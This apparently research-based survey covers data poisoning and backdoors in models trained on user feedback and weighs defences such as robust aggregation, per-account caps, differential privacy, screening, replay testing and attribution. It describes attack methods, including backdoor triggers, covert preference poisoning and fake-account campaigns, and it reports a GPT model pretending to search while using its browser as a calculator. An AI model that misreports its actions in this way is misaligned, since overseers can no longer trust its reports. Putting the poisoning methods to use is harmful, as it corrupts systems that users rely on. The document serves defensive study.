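A rule's breakdown point is the share of entries an attacker must control to move the result as far as they like. For the average, one entry is enough. For the median it is half, and for the trimmed mean it is any share larger than the one dropped at each end. Krum's guarantee requires $n$ to be greater than $2f+2$, so with two attackers it needs at least seven entries. With clipping, the result never exceeds the limit, but a large enough group of attackers can push it to the limit.

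A combined update can fall within the range of the honest values and still move a weight in the wrong direction. In an example from *Fall of Empires* (2019), three honest contributors send −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, which average 0.1, and two attackers send −4 and −2. The median of all five is −0.1, so the weight moves in the opposite direction from the honest average.

Real updates contain millions or billions of numbers. The median and trimmed mean treat each weight separately. Clipping limits the length of an update, and Krum measures the distance between whole updates.

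### Hiding within normal variation

Researchers developed most of these rules for distributed training, where several machines share the work, and federated learning, where a server combines updates from many people's devices. *A Little Is Enough* (Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg, 2019) showed that attackers could defeat the rules by sending updates close to the honest ones, as the attackers who sent 7 did.

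The attacker estimates the mean and standard deviation of each weight's updates from the machines they control, then shifts every weight by an amount that a few honest machines will exceed by chance. With 24 of 50 machines, the attacker needs two honest machines to send updates further from the mean than their own, which allows a shift of 1.75 standard deviations.

In a test on CIFAR-10 photographs, attackers controlled about 20% of 51 machines and shifted each weight by one standard deviation. Accuracy fell by 28% under plain averaging, 45% under the trimmed mean and 66% under Krum. Averaging did best because it diluted the small shifts, whereas Krum often adopted a malicious update in full. The attackers also planted a backdoor, a patch of bright pixels meant to trigger a particular label. The backdoor worked on 7% of test images under averaging, 81% under the trimmed mean and 95% under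 Krum. With larger shifts on an easier dataset, however, it worked every time under averaging.

Krum can also fail when there is only one attacker. In an experiment in *Analyzing Federated Learning through an Adversarial Lens* (2018), Krum chose the malicious participant's update in 26 of 40 rounds, although the other nine were honest.

### When simple clipping is enough

Attackers rarely control a fifth of the contributors to a large service. In *Back to the Drawing Board*, Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021) point out that an attacker would need 250 million devices to control a quarter of the users of Gboard, Google's phone keyboard. They consider 0.1% of contributors a realistic upper limit for attackers who can alter only the training data, and 0.01% for those who take over devices and write the model updates themselves.

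At those shares, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell fairly little even with averaging, from 86.6% to 85.1% when attackers altered the data and to 82.9% when they wrote the updates. Clipping kept the drop below one percentage point on all three datasets tested, as did rules that require more computation.

The table shows the accuracy of several rules with no attack, for 1,000 participants whose data differed.

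| Rule | Accuracy | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|
| Averaging | 86.6% | The baseline |
| Clipping | 86.6% | About the same |
| Trimmed mean | 86.6% | Sorting the values for every weight |
| Median | 84.2% | Sorting the values for every weight |
| Multi-Krum, which averages several updates that Krum picks | 86.2% | Comparing every pair of updates |
| Krum | 46.9% | Comparing every pair of updates |

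The computation needed to compare participants in pairs grows quickly, since 5,000 participants make about 12.5 million pairs. *A Practical and Secure Byzantine Robust Aggregator* (2025) presents a rule that has strong guarantees and reduces accuracy only marginally. Its running time grows almost in proportion to the size of its input.

Shejwalkar and colleagues provide the best argument for starting with clipping, but they studied only attacks that lower overall accuracy, not ones that plant a single false claim or backdoor. Their attackers were also limited because the server sampled only a few participants each round, so many rounds included no attacker.

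### Language models

Targeted attacks on language models have succeeded against robust aggregation rules, though the attackers made up a large share of the participants. In *Poison Once, Refuse Forever* (2025), two of ten participants taught a model to refuse requests about the Democratic Party. The model refused more than 90% of these requests even when the server used Multi-Krum or FreqFed, a newer rule that looks for unusual frequency patterns in the updates. Refusals on unrelated subjects stayed about as low as they were without a defence.

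Attackers can also adapt to the aggregation rule. *Stealth by Conformity* (2025) describes an attack that uses feedback from the aggregation process to decide how much to disguise each update. It raised attack success by an average of 47% against nine robust rules.

*Byzantine-Resilient Federated Large Language Model via Hypergraph Message Passing* (Li, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that compares each update with earlier checkpoints and with the other participants' updates, and suppresses updates that seem inconsistent in meaning. The method improved accuracy by 1.39% over an earlier defence and reduced perplexity by 35.5%.

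Unlike a federated server, a chat service calculates the updates itself, so a user cannot send it an arbitrary list of numbers. To use these rules, it would have to calculate one update per account, because an attacker with 200 examples would otherwise count as 200 contributors.

### Capping each account

A simpler defense is to cap the number of ratings accepted from each account. In the main experiments of *LLM Hypnosis*, 200 poisoned ratings were enough to change a model's multiple-choice answers, and one user could have supplied them all. With a cap of five ratings per account, an attacker would need 40 accounts to supply those 200.

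*Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) gives a general formula for the cost. It concerns Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks language models by users' votes, but the arithmetic also applies to training. For $N$ actions under a cap of $m$ per account, the attacker pays

$$\left\lceil \frac{N}{m} \right\rceil c_{\text{account}} + N c_{\text{action}} + c_{\text{setup}}.$$

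If an account costs $3 and each rating takes five cents of labour, 200 ratings cost $13 from one account and $130 from 40 accounts, ignoring the cost of setting up the attack. The cap raises the price tenfold, but $130 is still cheap.

The length of the period a cap covers matters as much as the number of contributions it allows. A service that retrains every five hours and accepts five ratings per account in each cycle would accept 200 ratings from one account in a little over eight days. The operator also has to cap the size of each contribution, because the attack emails in the SpamBayes experiments were few but each contained a whole dictionary.

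Caps discard honest data as well as malicious data, so they can help an attacker who can buy accounts cheaply. Suppose 900 honest users give two ratings each and 100 enthusiasts give 50 each, for a total of 6,800. A cap of five ratings per account leaves 2,300. An attacker with one account then supplies five of 2,305 ratings, or 0.2%. But an attacker who buys 40 accounts and submits five ratings from each supplies 2.9% of all ratings without the cap and 8% with it.

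The Chatbot Arena study suggests basing the cap on honest users' behaviour. Setting it at their median number of actions, for example, would leave at least half of them unaffected. Shejwalkar and colleagues found that limiting each participant's data was highly effective against poisoned data even with plain averaging, but they assumed that the operator had already dealt with fake accounts.

### Fake accounts and identity checks

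Attackers can make the accounts they buy or create look independent of one another. Selvam, Baxter and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Gaming Consensus* for Community Notes, where users of the social network X write and rate corrections to misleading posts. A note appears publicly only if raters who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. The system learns each rater's viewpoint from their past ratings, and gives a note a high score only if a shared viewpoint cannot explain its support.

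An attacker can therefore prepare accounts by rating other notes as people with different viewpoints would, and then have all the accounts approve the target note. In a simulation on X's published data, 100 accounts that each rated 100 notes covered most of the range of viewpoints. Fewer than ten ratings from these accounts could then push 7.0% of the notes with below-median scores over the threshold for publication. The figure rises to 10.7% if attackers can imitate more extreme users.

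Selvam and colleagues estimate the cost at $30.50 per note, which pays for ten accounts, each with a $3-a-month phone plan, and ten ratings at five cents each. The estimate considers only the core of the algorithm. X also looks for accounts that repeatedly rate together, which makes the accounts harder to reuse.

Stricter identity checks would make extra accounts more expensive but exclude some honest people, such as those with new accounts or phone numbers from carriers the service does not trust. Requiring a login on Chatbot Arena could also give the operator a less natural sample of use, because people may ask different questions when they are no longer anonymous.

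Monitoring contributors' behaviour burdens honest users less but is easier to evade. On Chatbot Arena, a statistical test could detect attackers who voted at random whenever their target model was absent, but not those who followed the public ranking in those votes.

Selvam and colleagues prefer to ask users for ratings. X now recalculates each note's score using only ratings it requested from contributors, and holds the note back if this score differs too much from the original. If a system asked a random 1% of users, an attacker would need 100 times as many accounts to get the same number of votes into the sample, and honest users would face no extra checks. A chatbot operator could copy this, but users asked to rate their own conversations would still be rating responses to prompts they wrote. Asking people to rate strangers' conversations would avoid that problem but raise privacy concerns.

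### Guarantees from noise and from separate models

Differential privacy mathematically limits one person's influence on a trained model. Researchers invented it to stop the model from revealing whether someone's data was in the training set. Training is $\varepsilon$-differentially private if changing one person's data can raise the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most $e^{\varepsilon}$. Operators usually achieve this by clipping each contribution and adding random noise to the total.

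If an attacker controls $k$ people's data, the limit becomes

$$P_{\text{poisoned}} \le e^{k\varepsilon} P_{\text{clean}}.$$

Suppose $\varepsilon$ is 0.1 and training has a 1% chance of producing a model that repeats a certain false claim. An attacker with ten accounts can raise that chance to at most 2.7%. With 40 accounts the limit is 55%, and with 47 or more it exceeds 100%, so it no longer provides any guarantee.

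Ma, Zhu and Hsu (2019) showed in *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners* that differential privacy limits how much an attacker can reduce their loss, which measures how far the model is from what the attacker wants. If the model is trained with $\varepsilon$-differential privacy, reducing this loss by a factor of $\tau$ requires changing at least $(\ln \tau)/\varepsilon$ examples, or 24 for a tenfold reduction when $\varepsilon$ is 0.1. Their attacks reduced the loss by less than the limit allows, so the real protection may be stronger. The common relaxed version of differential privacy, which allows a small probability of exceeding the $\varepsilon$ limit, gives a weaker guarantee.

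Ma and colleagues' limit is based on the number of examples, so a user who contributes many examples counts many times. *Unraveling the Connections between Privacy and Certified Robustness in Federated Learning* (2022) applies the same reasoning to users and calculates how many malicious users there can be without changing a given prediction.

Other certified defences train separate models on disjoint parts of the data and combine their answers by vote. *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) lists one such defence, by Levine and Feizi (2021). If the operator assigns every account to one of 50 models, each malicious account can change only one vote. When 35 models give one answer and 15 another, nine malicious accounts can reduce the lead to 26 against 24 but cannot reverse it, whereas the 40 accounts from the earlier example could.

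Limiting each contributor's influence can lower accuracy considerably. In Shejwalkar and colleagues' comparison, averaging reached 86.6% accuracy, a certified ensemble reached 74.2%, and a method that clips and adds noise reached 64.1%. An ensemble also has to store and run many models, though using small adapters on one shared model would reduce the storage. Voting suits short answers better than essays, because 50 models would write 50 different essays.

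### Where there is no honest majority

In majority-vote training, every vote is one of the model's own answers, so counting the votes more robustly does not protect against planted prompts. The operator has to limit who supplies the prompts instead. In Khattar and colleagues' main experiments, a cap of five prompts per account would have cut a single attacker's share of the prompts from 38% to about 6%.

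Taking the median rating leaves a similar gap on subjects that only the attacker rates. If 40 fake accounts approve of a false claim about an obscure company and nobody else rates it, the median is the attacker's rating. The operator could count every user who didn't rate the claim as a zero, which would bring the median to zero. But the model would then learn nothing from ratings on any subject that fewer than half of its users rate.

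*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) finds the same weakness in methods that learn from several people's preferences. In the paper's example, one rater gains great influence by pretending to care about a feature that matters to nobody. The resulting model can be almost arbitrarily bad for the group.

The proposed remedy estimates each person's preferences separately, takes the median across people for each feature, and chooses the model that does best under a cautious reading of those medians. This leaves people little reason to lie, but only if each person has rated enough varied examples, and most chatbot users rate very few. With $k$ people, any method that removes every reason to lie can in the worst case deliver only $1/k$ of the total benefit that the best model would provide.

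A different kind of defence doesn't need an honest majority. In *Defense Against Reward Poisoning Attacks in Reinforcement Learning*, Banihashem, Singla and Radanovic (2021) assume that the attacker has changed the rewards by the smallest amount that achieves the attacker's goal. The learner works out which original rewards are consistent with this assumption and chooses the behaviour that does best under the worst of them. An attacker who makes larger changes than necessary breaks the assumption.

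### The cost to honest minorities

Robust rules limit the influence of unusual contributions, even when they come from honest users. Suppose 80 users' data would lower a weight by 1, and 20 users who write in another language would raise it by 1. The average is −0.6. A trimmed mean that drops 20 values at each end removes the whole minority and gives −1, as does the median. This would be the right result if the 20 were attackers, but the values alone are not enough to distinguish the two cases. Krum's 46.9% accuracy with no attacker present is probably the clearest measure of how much harm this can do.

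Rules that demand broad agreement can also suppress good contributions. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (Truong, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports simulations in which at least 40% of helpful notes went unpublished when raters were honest and each rated a realistic number of notes. The system also removes raters who often disagree with the consensus. This filter worked against saboteurs who marked down helpful notes, as long as they made up less than about 12% of raters. Above that share, the saboteurs shifted the consensus, so the filter stopped removing them and no helpful notes were published.

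Clipping can avoid much of the problem because it limits the size of each person's update but keeps its direction. The 20 users in the example therefore keep their influence, and the result stays at −0.6. Clipping also did not reduce accuracy in Shejwalkar and colleagues' comparison. However, 20 attackers who stay under the limit would keep their influence too.

An operator could also combine contributions within each language or subject before combining the groups, so that no one is an outlier just for belonging to a small group. But this makes small groups easier for an attacker to control. In a language with 30 active raters, 40 fake accounts would be the majority.

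## Screening queries and testing each update

Besides limiting each contributor's influence, operators can screen each conversation on arrival, look for coordinated campaigns, and wait before training on new data. They can also require every updated model to pass a set of tests, called a release gate, before it serves users. If a poisoned model still gets through, they can restore an earlier checkpoint.

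### Screening ten million conversations

Suppose a service collects 10 million conversations, 200 of them poisoned. Its screen catches all 200 but wrongly flags 1% of the honest ones. That makes about 100,000 false alarms, so only about one flag in 500 is correct. For half the flags to be correct, the screen would have to wrongly flag only one honest conversation in 50,000.

Whether this is acceptable depends on what the operator does with flagged conversations. Dropping them all from the training data would be worthwhile, because it would remove all the poison and lose only 1% of the data. Banning the users who sent them could punish 100,000 honest people to stop at most 200 attackers. Staff could read the flagged conversations first, but at two minutes each this would take more than 3,300 hours.

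Dropping data can also do harm if the false alarms cluster. For example, a screen that flags most conversations about vaccines would remove honest ratings that might have counteracted a false claim about vaccines.

Real screens also miss poison. *The Alignment Illusion* (2025) reports tests on poisoned preference pairs for image generators. A detector that looked for unusual examples caught 6.4% of the poison when it wrongly flagged 1% of clean pairs, and 23.8% when it wrongly flagged 5%. At the 1% false-positive rate, such a detector would find about 13 of the 200 poisoned conversations, and one in 7,800 flagged conversations would be poisoned.

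Screening works best when the poison looks suspicious, as it did in Feng and colleagues' tests, where a classifier caught every attack. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) made poison that looks harmless. They told a language model to love a subject, such as Catholicism, and to answer ordinary questions briefly. They then removed every answer in which a filter detected the subject. Other models still picked up the preference when trained on the remaining answers.

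A judge model that was given the subject and an exact description of how the attack worked flagged only 1.4% to 5.8% of the poisoned examples, about as often as such filters flag clean data. After the judge removed those examples, GPT-4.1 still named Catholicism in 66% of answers to questions about its favourites. Having another model reword every answer reduced this only to 44%. The attack still worked after each of the 11 defences that examined or altered the data, although simpler versions of the same filters caught every example of an ordinary backdoor with an odd trigger word.

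This attack would be hard to carry out through a chat service. The attacker supplied the answers as well as the questions, and in the main tests every training example was poisoned. The attack's success also depended on the proportion of training examples that were poisoned, whereas the success of the backdoors in Souly and colleagues' experiments depended on the number.

### Similar prompts and linked accounts

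Attackers usually have to repeat themselves, and repetition can reveal a campaign even if each message looks harmless. Suppose 20 conversations in each training cycle normally mention a small company. If attackers add 200, the total is 11 times the usual number. But if 50,000 conversations normally mention interest rates, the total typically varies by about 220 by chance, so another 200 would not stand out.

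The operator then has to distinguish a poisoning campaign from a news story or a homework assignment, which also produce many similar prompts. Account records can help, since 40 accounts opened on the same day that rate the same few answers are more suspicious than 40 long-standing accounts with varied histories.

Screening only for exact copies is not enough. NIST, the US standards agency, describes an attack on the malware-scanning service VirusTotal in its 2025 report on adversarial machine learning (AI 100-2 E2025). Someone submitted similar but not identical samples of one ransomware family, and the service came to misclassify that family.

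Most of the evidence on detecting linked accounts comes from other kinds of service. For example, Ramachandran and colleagues used clustering to find compromised accounts at a webmail provider. No one seems to have published a test of such detection on a language model's training data, and NIST's advice on poisoning does not cover linked accounts.

### Holding data back before training

Delaying training on new data gives the operator time to detect a poisoning campaign. If an operator needs three days to identify a fake account, holding data for a week would keep most of that account's ratings out of training. A service that updates its model every five hours would have done so 14 times in those three days.

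The delay is a drawback for reinforcement learning like Cursor's, which needs fresh data from the current model. Preference tuning can use older ratings more easily.

Waiting also lets the operator examine a whole batch at once. *SAFER* (2025) uses a reward model's internal features to find preference labels that look wrong. This could help against small attacks, since the paper cites one that gets past conventional defences by reversing only 0.3% of the labels.

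### Why benchmark scores stay level

Ordinary measures such as accuracy usually reveal poisoning that degrades a model, but NIST calls targeted poisoning "notoriously challenging to defend against".

Suppose a model answers 80% of a 1,000-question benchmark correctly, and poisoning teaches it one false claim about one company. The benchmark probably has no question about that company. If it did, the score would fall by 0.1 points, while switching to another 1,000 questions of the same difficulty would typically move it by more than a point.

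In *Winter Soldier*, Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues (2025) taught language models a secret response to a secret prompt by poisoning less than 0.005% of the training tokens. Neither the prompt nor the response appeared in the training data, and benchmark scores did not fall.

Scoring each kind of task separately reveals more than an overall score. In a small manual trial of several Claude models, *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) found that results on database and login code stayed stable from version to version while results on structured data tasks got worse. *Alteron* (2026) found that a text classifier could improve overall yet fail more often on inputs altered in ways that should not have changed its decision. Neither paper studied poisoning, but an average could hide the effect of a targeted attack in the same way.

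### Comparing the old and new models

An operator can give both versions the same requests and look for differences. *RADE* (2026) proposes a simple measure:

$$D = \Pr\left[g_{\text{old}}(x) \neq g_{\text{new}}(x)\right].$$

Here $x$ is a request and $g(x)$ is the kind of outcome it leads to, such as an answer, a refusal or a referral to a person. If the versions differ on 300 of 100,000 requests, $D$ is 0.3%, and staff can read those 300. But $D$ misses changes in an answer's content. A model that starts describing a healthy company as bankrupt still gives an answer, so the change doesn't increase $D$.

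OpenAI also compares content. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which the new model writes the next reply in real ChatGPT conversations and another model grades that reply for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. The researchers tested the method on about 1.3 million conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series.

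When the frequency of a kind of misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the replay predicted the direction of the change correctly 84% of the time. OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts covers only disallowed content, such as sexual material. For those kinds of misbehaviour, the replay was right 92% of the time, compared with 54% for the difficult prompts. The replay's forecasts of how often each kind would occur were less reliable. It underestimated by a factor of 21 how often GPT-5.4 would use its web browser as a calculator while pretending to search, mainly because the test environment did not match the real one.

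Williams and colleagues warn that replay can miss rare failures. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of one million. The grader also has to recognise the answer as wrong, which may be difficult for a false claim about an obscure company. If the operator has already found a suspicious cluster of prompts, replaying those would be a better test than replaying a random sample.

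### Searching for an unknown change

Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea (*Localize-and-Detect*, 2026) search for a targeted change without knowing its subject. They poisoned 108 copies of Llama 3.1 8B so that each would insert a name, a sentence or a member of some category into its answers on one type of task. Their method compares each poisoned model with the original on 141 types of task and picks the three on which their next-word predictions differ most. It then looks for a phrase that appears in at least 60% of the poisoned model's answers but in none of the original's.

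The method identified the right task for 56 of the 108 models, including 45 of the 53 in which the attack had worked well. It wrongly flagged one of 30 clean models. At that rate, a service that updated its model every five hours would get a false alarm about once a week.

The phrase search gave worse results when the researchers ran it on all 141 tasks. It flagged 21 of the 30 clean models, because ordinary training also introduces new phrases. But when the list of tasks to search left out the poisoned one, the method missed 100 of the 108 poisoned models.

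Sun and colleagues also tested the method against attackers who knew how it worked. Twelve attacks that varied the wording were all weaker than the originals, and the method caught the two that still worked well. Another attack, which rotated among five names for its subject, remained effective and escaped detection because no single name appeared often enough.

Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025), in *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*, gave an AI agent the training data and access to the model before and after fine-tuning. The agent could read examples, question both versions and run a benchmark of harmful requests, which it could tailor, for instance by adding a trigger it had found in the data. The table shows the share of audits of poisoned models in which the agent flagged the model, at three false-alarm rates.

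| What the agent could use | No false alarms | 1% false alarms | 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard benchmark only | 0.6% | 19.4% | 29.4% |
| Training data only | 18.1% | 23.1% | 43.1% |
| Data, both models and tailored benchmark | 45.3% | 47.7% | 57.6% |
| The same, plus summaries of the data | 0% | 4.2% | 59.5% |
| The same, plus the ability to run code | 6.2% | 56.2% | 60.1% |

The headline figure of 56.2% is unreliable because each set of tools was tested in only 100 audits of harmless models. A false-alarm rate of 1% is therefore one audit, and a single high score can change the threshold greatly. The results without the summaries are more stable. Egler and colleagues also studied customers who upload a whole dataset to train their own model, whereas a poisoner's ratings would be a tiny part of a chat service's data.

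### Planted questions on sensitive subjects

The operator can also keep a private list of questions on subjects that attackers are likely to choose, such as elections, medicines, large companies and secure coding, and ask every version each question many times. If the old model makes a false claim in 10 of 200 answers and the new one in 30, the difference is unlikely to be chance. If the rate rises by only half a percentage point with each update, comparing consecutive versions will not reveal it, so the operator should also compare the new model with a much older checkpoint. Like Google's fixed test set, the list covers only the subjects somebody thought to include.

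The test list should include both multiple-choice and open-ended questions, because in *LLM Hypnosis*, false facts appeared in multiple-choice answers but mostly not in open-ended ones.

Draganov and colleagues asked models they had poisoned to favour Ronald Reagan direct questions, such as what their favourite thing was. A judge flagged a problem in every test of the poisoned models, but also in 30% of tests of a clean model. The questions were much less effective at detecting poisoning when the preference appeared only after a trigger.

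### Releasing to a few users first

*Behavioral Consistency in Machine Learning* (2026) sets out four stages that an update should pass before full release, including tests on fixed prompts, a dark launch of the kind Bursztein recommends for spam filters, and a "canary" release to a small share of users. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) suggests giving a change to 5% to 10% of traffic, watching it for 24 to 48 hours, and reversing it immediately if the results get worse. That advice is about changes to prompts, but it would also suit changes to weights.

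A two-day trial is too long for a five-hour training cycle, since nine more versions would be ready before it ended. The trial may also include too few users to reveal a targeted change. If an attack plants a false claim about a company, and 20 people a day ask about that company, a release to 5% of users would reach about one of them each day.

After the problems with GPT-4o, OpenAI said it might add an "alpha" phase in which interested users try a model before launch and comment on it. Volunteers may notice problems that the metrics miss, but attackers could also volunteer, so a model should not pass on the volunteers' approval alone.

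### Restoring a checkpoint and finding the cause

If poison gets through, the operator has to find the last good checkpoint. Ten days of five-hour cycles would produce 48 checkpoints. A binary search would find the first bad one in about six tests, but only if the poisoned behaviour appeared at one point and stayed. Reverting to the last good checkpoint also discards everything the model has since learned from honest users.

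The operator then has to find the poisoned examples, or the next round of training may teach the same behaviour again. Training-data attribution estimates how much each example contributed to a particular output. One common score for an example $z$ and an unwanted answer $y$ is

$$\sum_t \eta_t\,\nabla \ell(w_t, z) \cdot \nabla \ell(w_t, y),$$

where $w_t$ is the model's weights at step $t$, $\eta_t$ is the step size and $\ell$ is the loss. A positive score means that training on $z$ tended to make $y$ more likely.

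Tracing can make an investigation manageable even if it doesn't identify the poisoned conversations exactly. If all 200 poisoned conversations ranked among the top 10,000 of 10 million, one in 50 of that top group would be poisoned, and staff could search the group for linked accounts. But the operator has to notice the unwanted answer before tracing it.

*Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) describes tests of attribution methods on three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The researchers planted harmful, backdoored or false examples and measured how highly each method ranked them. They trained only adapters because calculating gradients for all the weights takes a lot of memory and computing time. *DATE-LM* (2025) provides a benchmark for comparing attribution methods, and *Follow the Gradient* (2026) applies attribution to training data that makes models less safe.

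Unlearning methods try to remove the effect of known examples without retraining the model from scratch. *MUBox* (2025) found that their success against poison in image classifiers varied greatly with the attack and the setting, even when the operator had identified the poisoned data. One method preserved the classifier's accuracy when unlearning 2,500 images but not 5,000.

Poisoning is harder to undo when defenders have found only some of the poisoned examples. Schoepf and Foster (2024) point out in *Potion* that retraining on the remaining data can then bring a backdoor back. Their method works from a partial set of poisoned examples and reduced the average accuracy lost to unlearning from 5.68% to 1.41%.

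### What NIST recommends

To protect against targeted poisoning, NIST recommends controlling who can alter training data, checking and cleaning the data, and recording where it came from. It also mentions differential privacy but warns about lower accuracy. For backdoors, it adds inspecting the trained model and tracing an attack to its source, which it calls "poison forensics". Developers should also treat a generative model as an untrusted component and limit the damage its outputs can do.

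This advice is sensible, but much of it assumes that the operator can keep attackers away from the data, and a service that learns from the public lets them contribute to it. NIST acknowledges that most backdoor defences were designed to protect image classifiers against fixed triggers. It also cites research showing that a backdoor can't be distinguished from a natural pattern in the data without assumptions about the attack.

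NIST presents Tay, Gmail and VirusTotal as real examples of the risks of online learning. Microsoft has not confirmed NIST's statement that Tay "was updated in real-time".

### What companies disclose, and the conflict with privacy

OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, updated in March 2026, says that ChatGPT learns from people's conversations unless they opt out. OpenAI also says it removes personal identifiers from training data where possible. Anthropic, which makes Claude, uses automated tools to "filter or obfuscate sensitive data".

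These filters protect privacy and are not designed to detect poisoning. Neither company appears to have published how it screens conversations or ratings for poison, how much data it rejects, or how often the screening makes mistakes. They may withhold these details to avoid helping attackers, but without them outsiders cannot judge how well the screening works.

Investigating an attack requires records of who said what, and privacy rules limit those records. Anthropic keeps conversations for five years if the user allows training on them and for 30 days otherwise. It excludes deleted conversations from future training, but deletion cannot undo past training. If deleting a conversation also erased the operator's copy, an attacker could destroy the evidence after the model had learned from it. *Hard to Forget* (2021) describes another abuse of deletion, in which users submit data designed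 to make unlearning slow and then ask the operator to remove it.

Testing on real conversations raises similar problems. Before replaying conversations, Williams and colleagues removed account identifiers and excluded temporary chats, business customers and people who had opted out of training. This protects users, but the results may not represent the excluded groups, and testers cannot trace a bad answer to the account whose conversations caused it. Replaying public conversations from WildChat avoids using private records but gives less accurate forecasts, which were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for OpenAI's own data.

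An operator could replace account names with random codes and keep the key separately for investigations. Staff could then see that the same 40 accounts always approve the same answers without knowing whose they are. OpenAI already restricts and logs staff access to users' content, and could do the same for the key. The records would still not be anonymous, because people often reveal who they are in their conversations.
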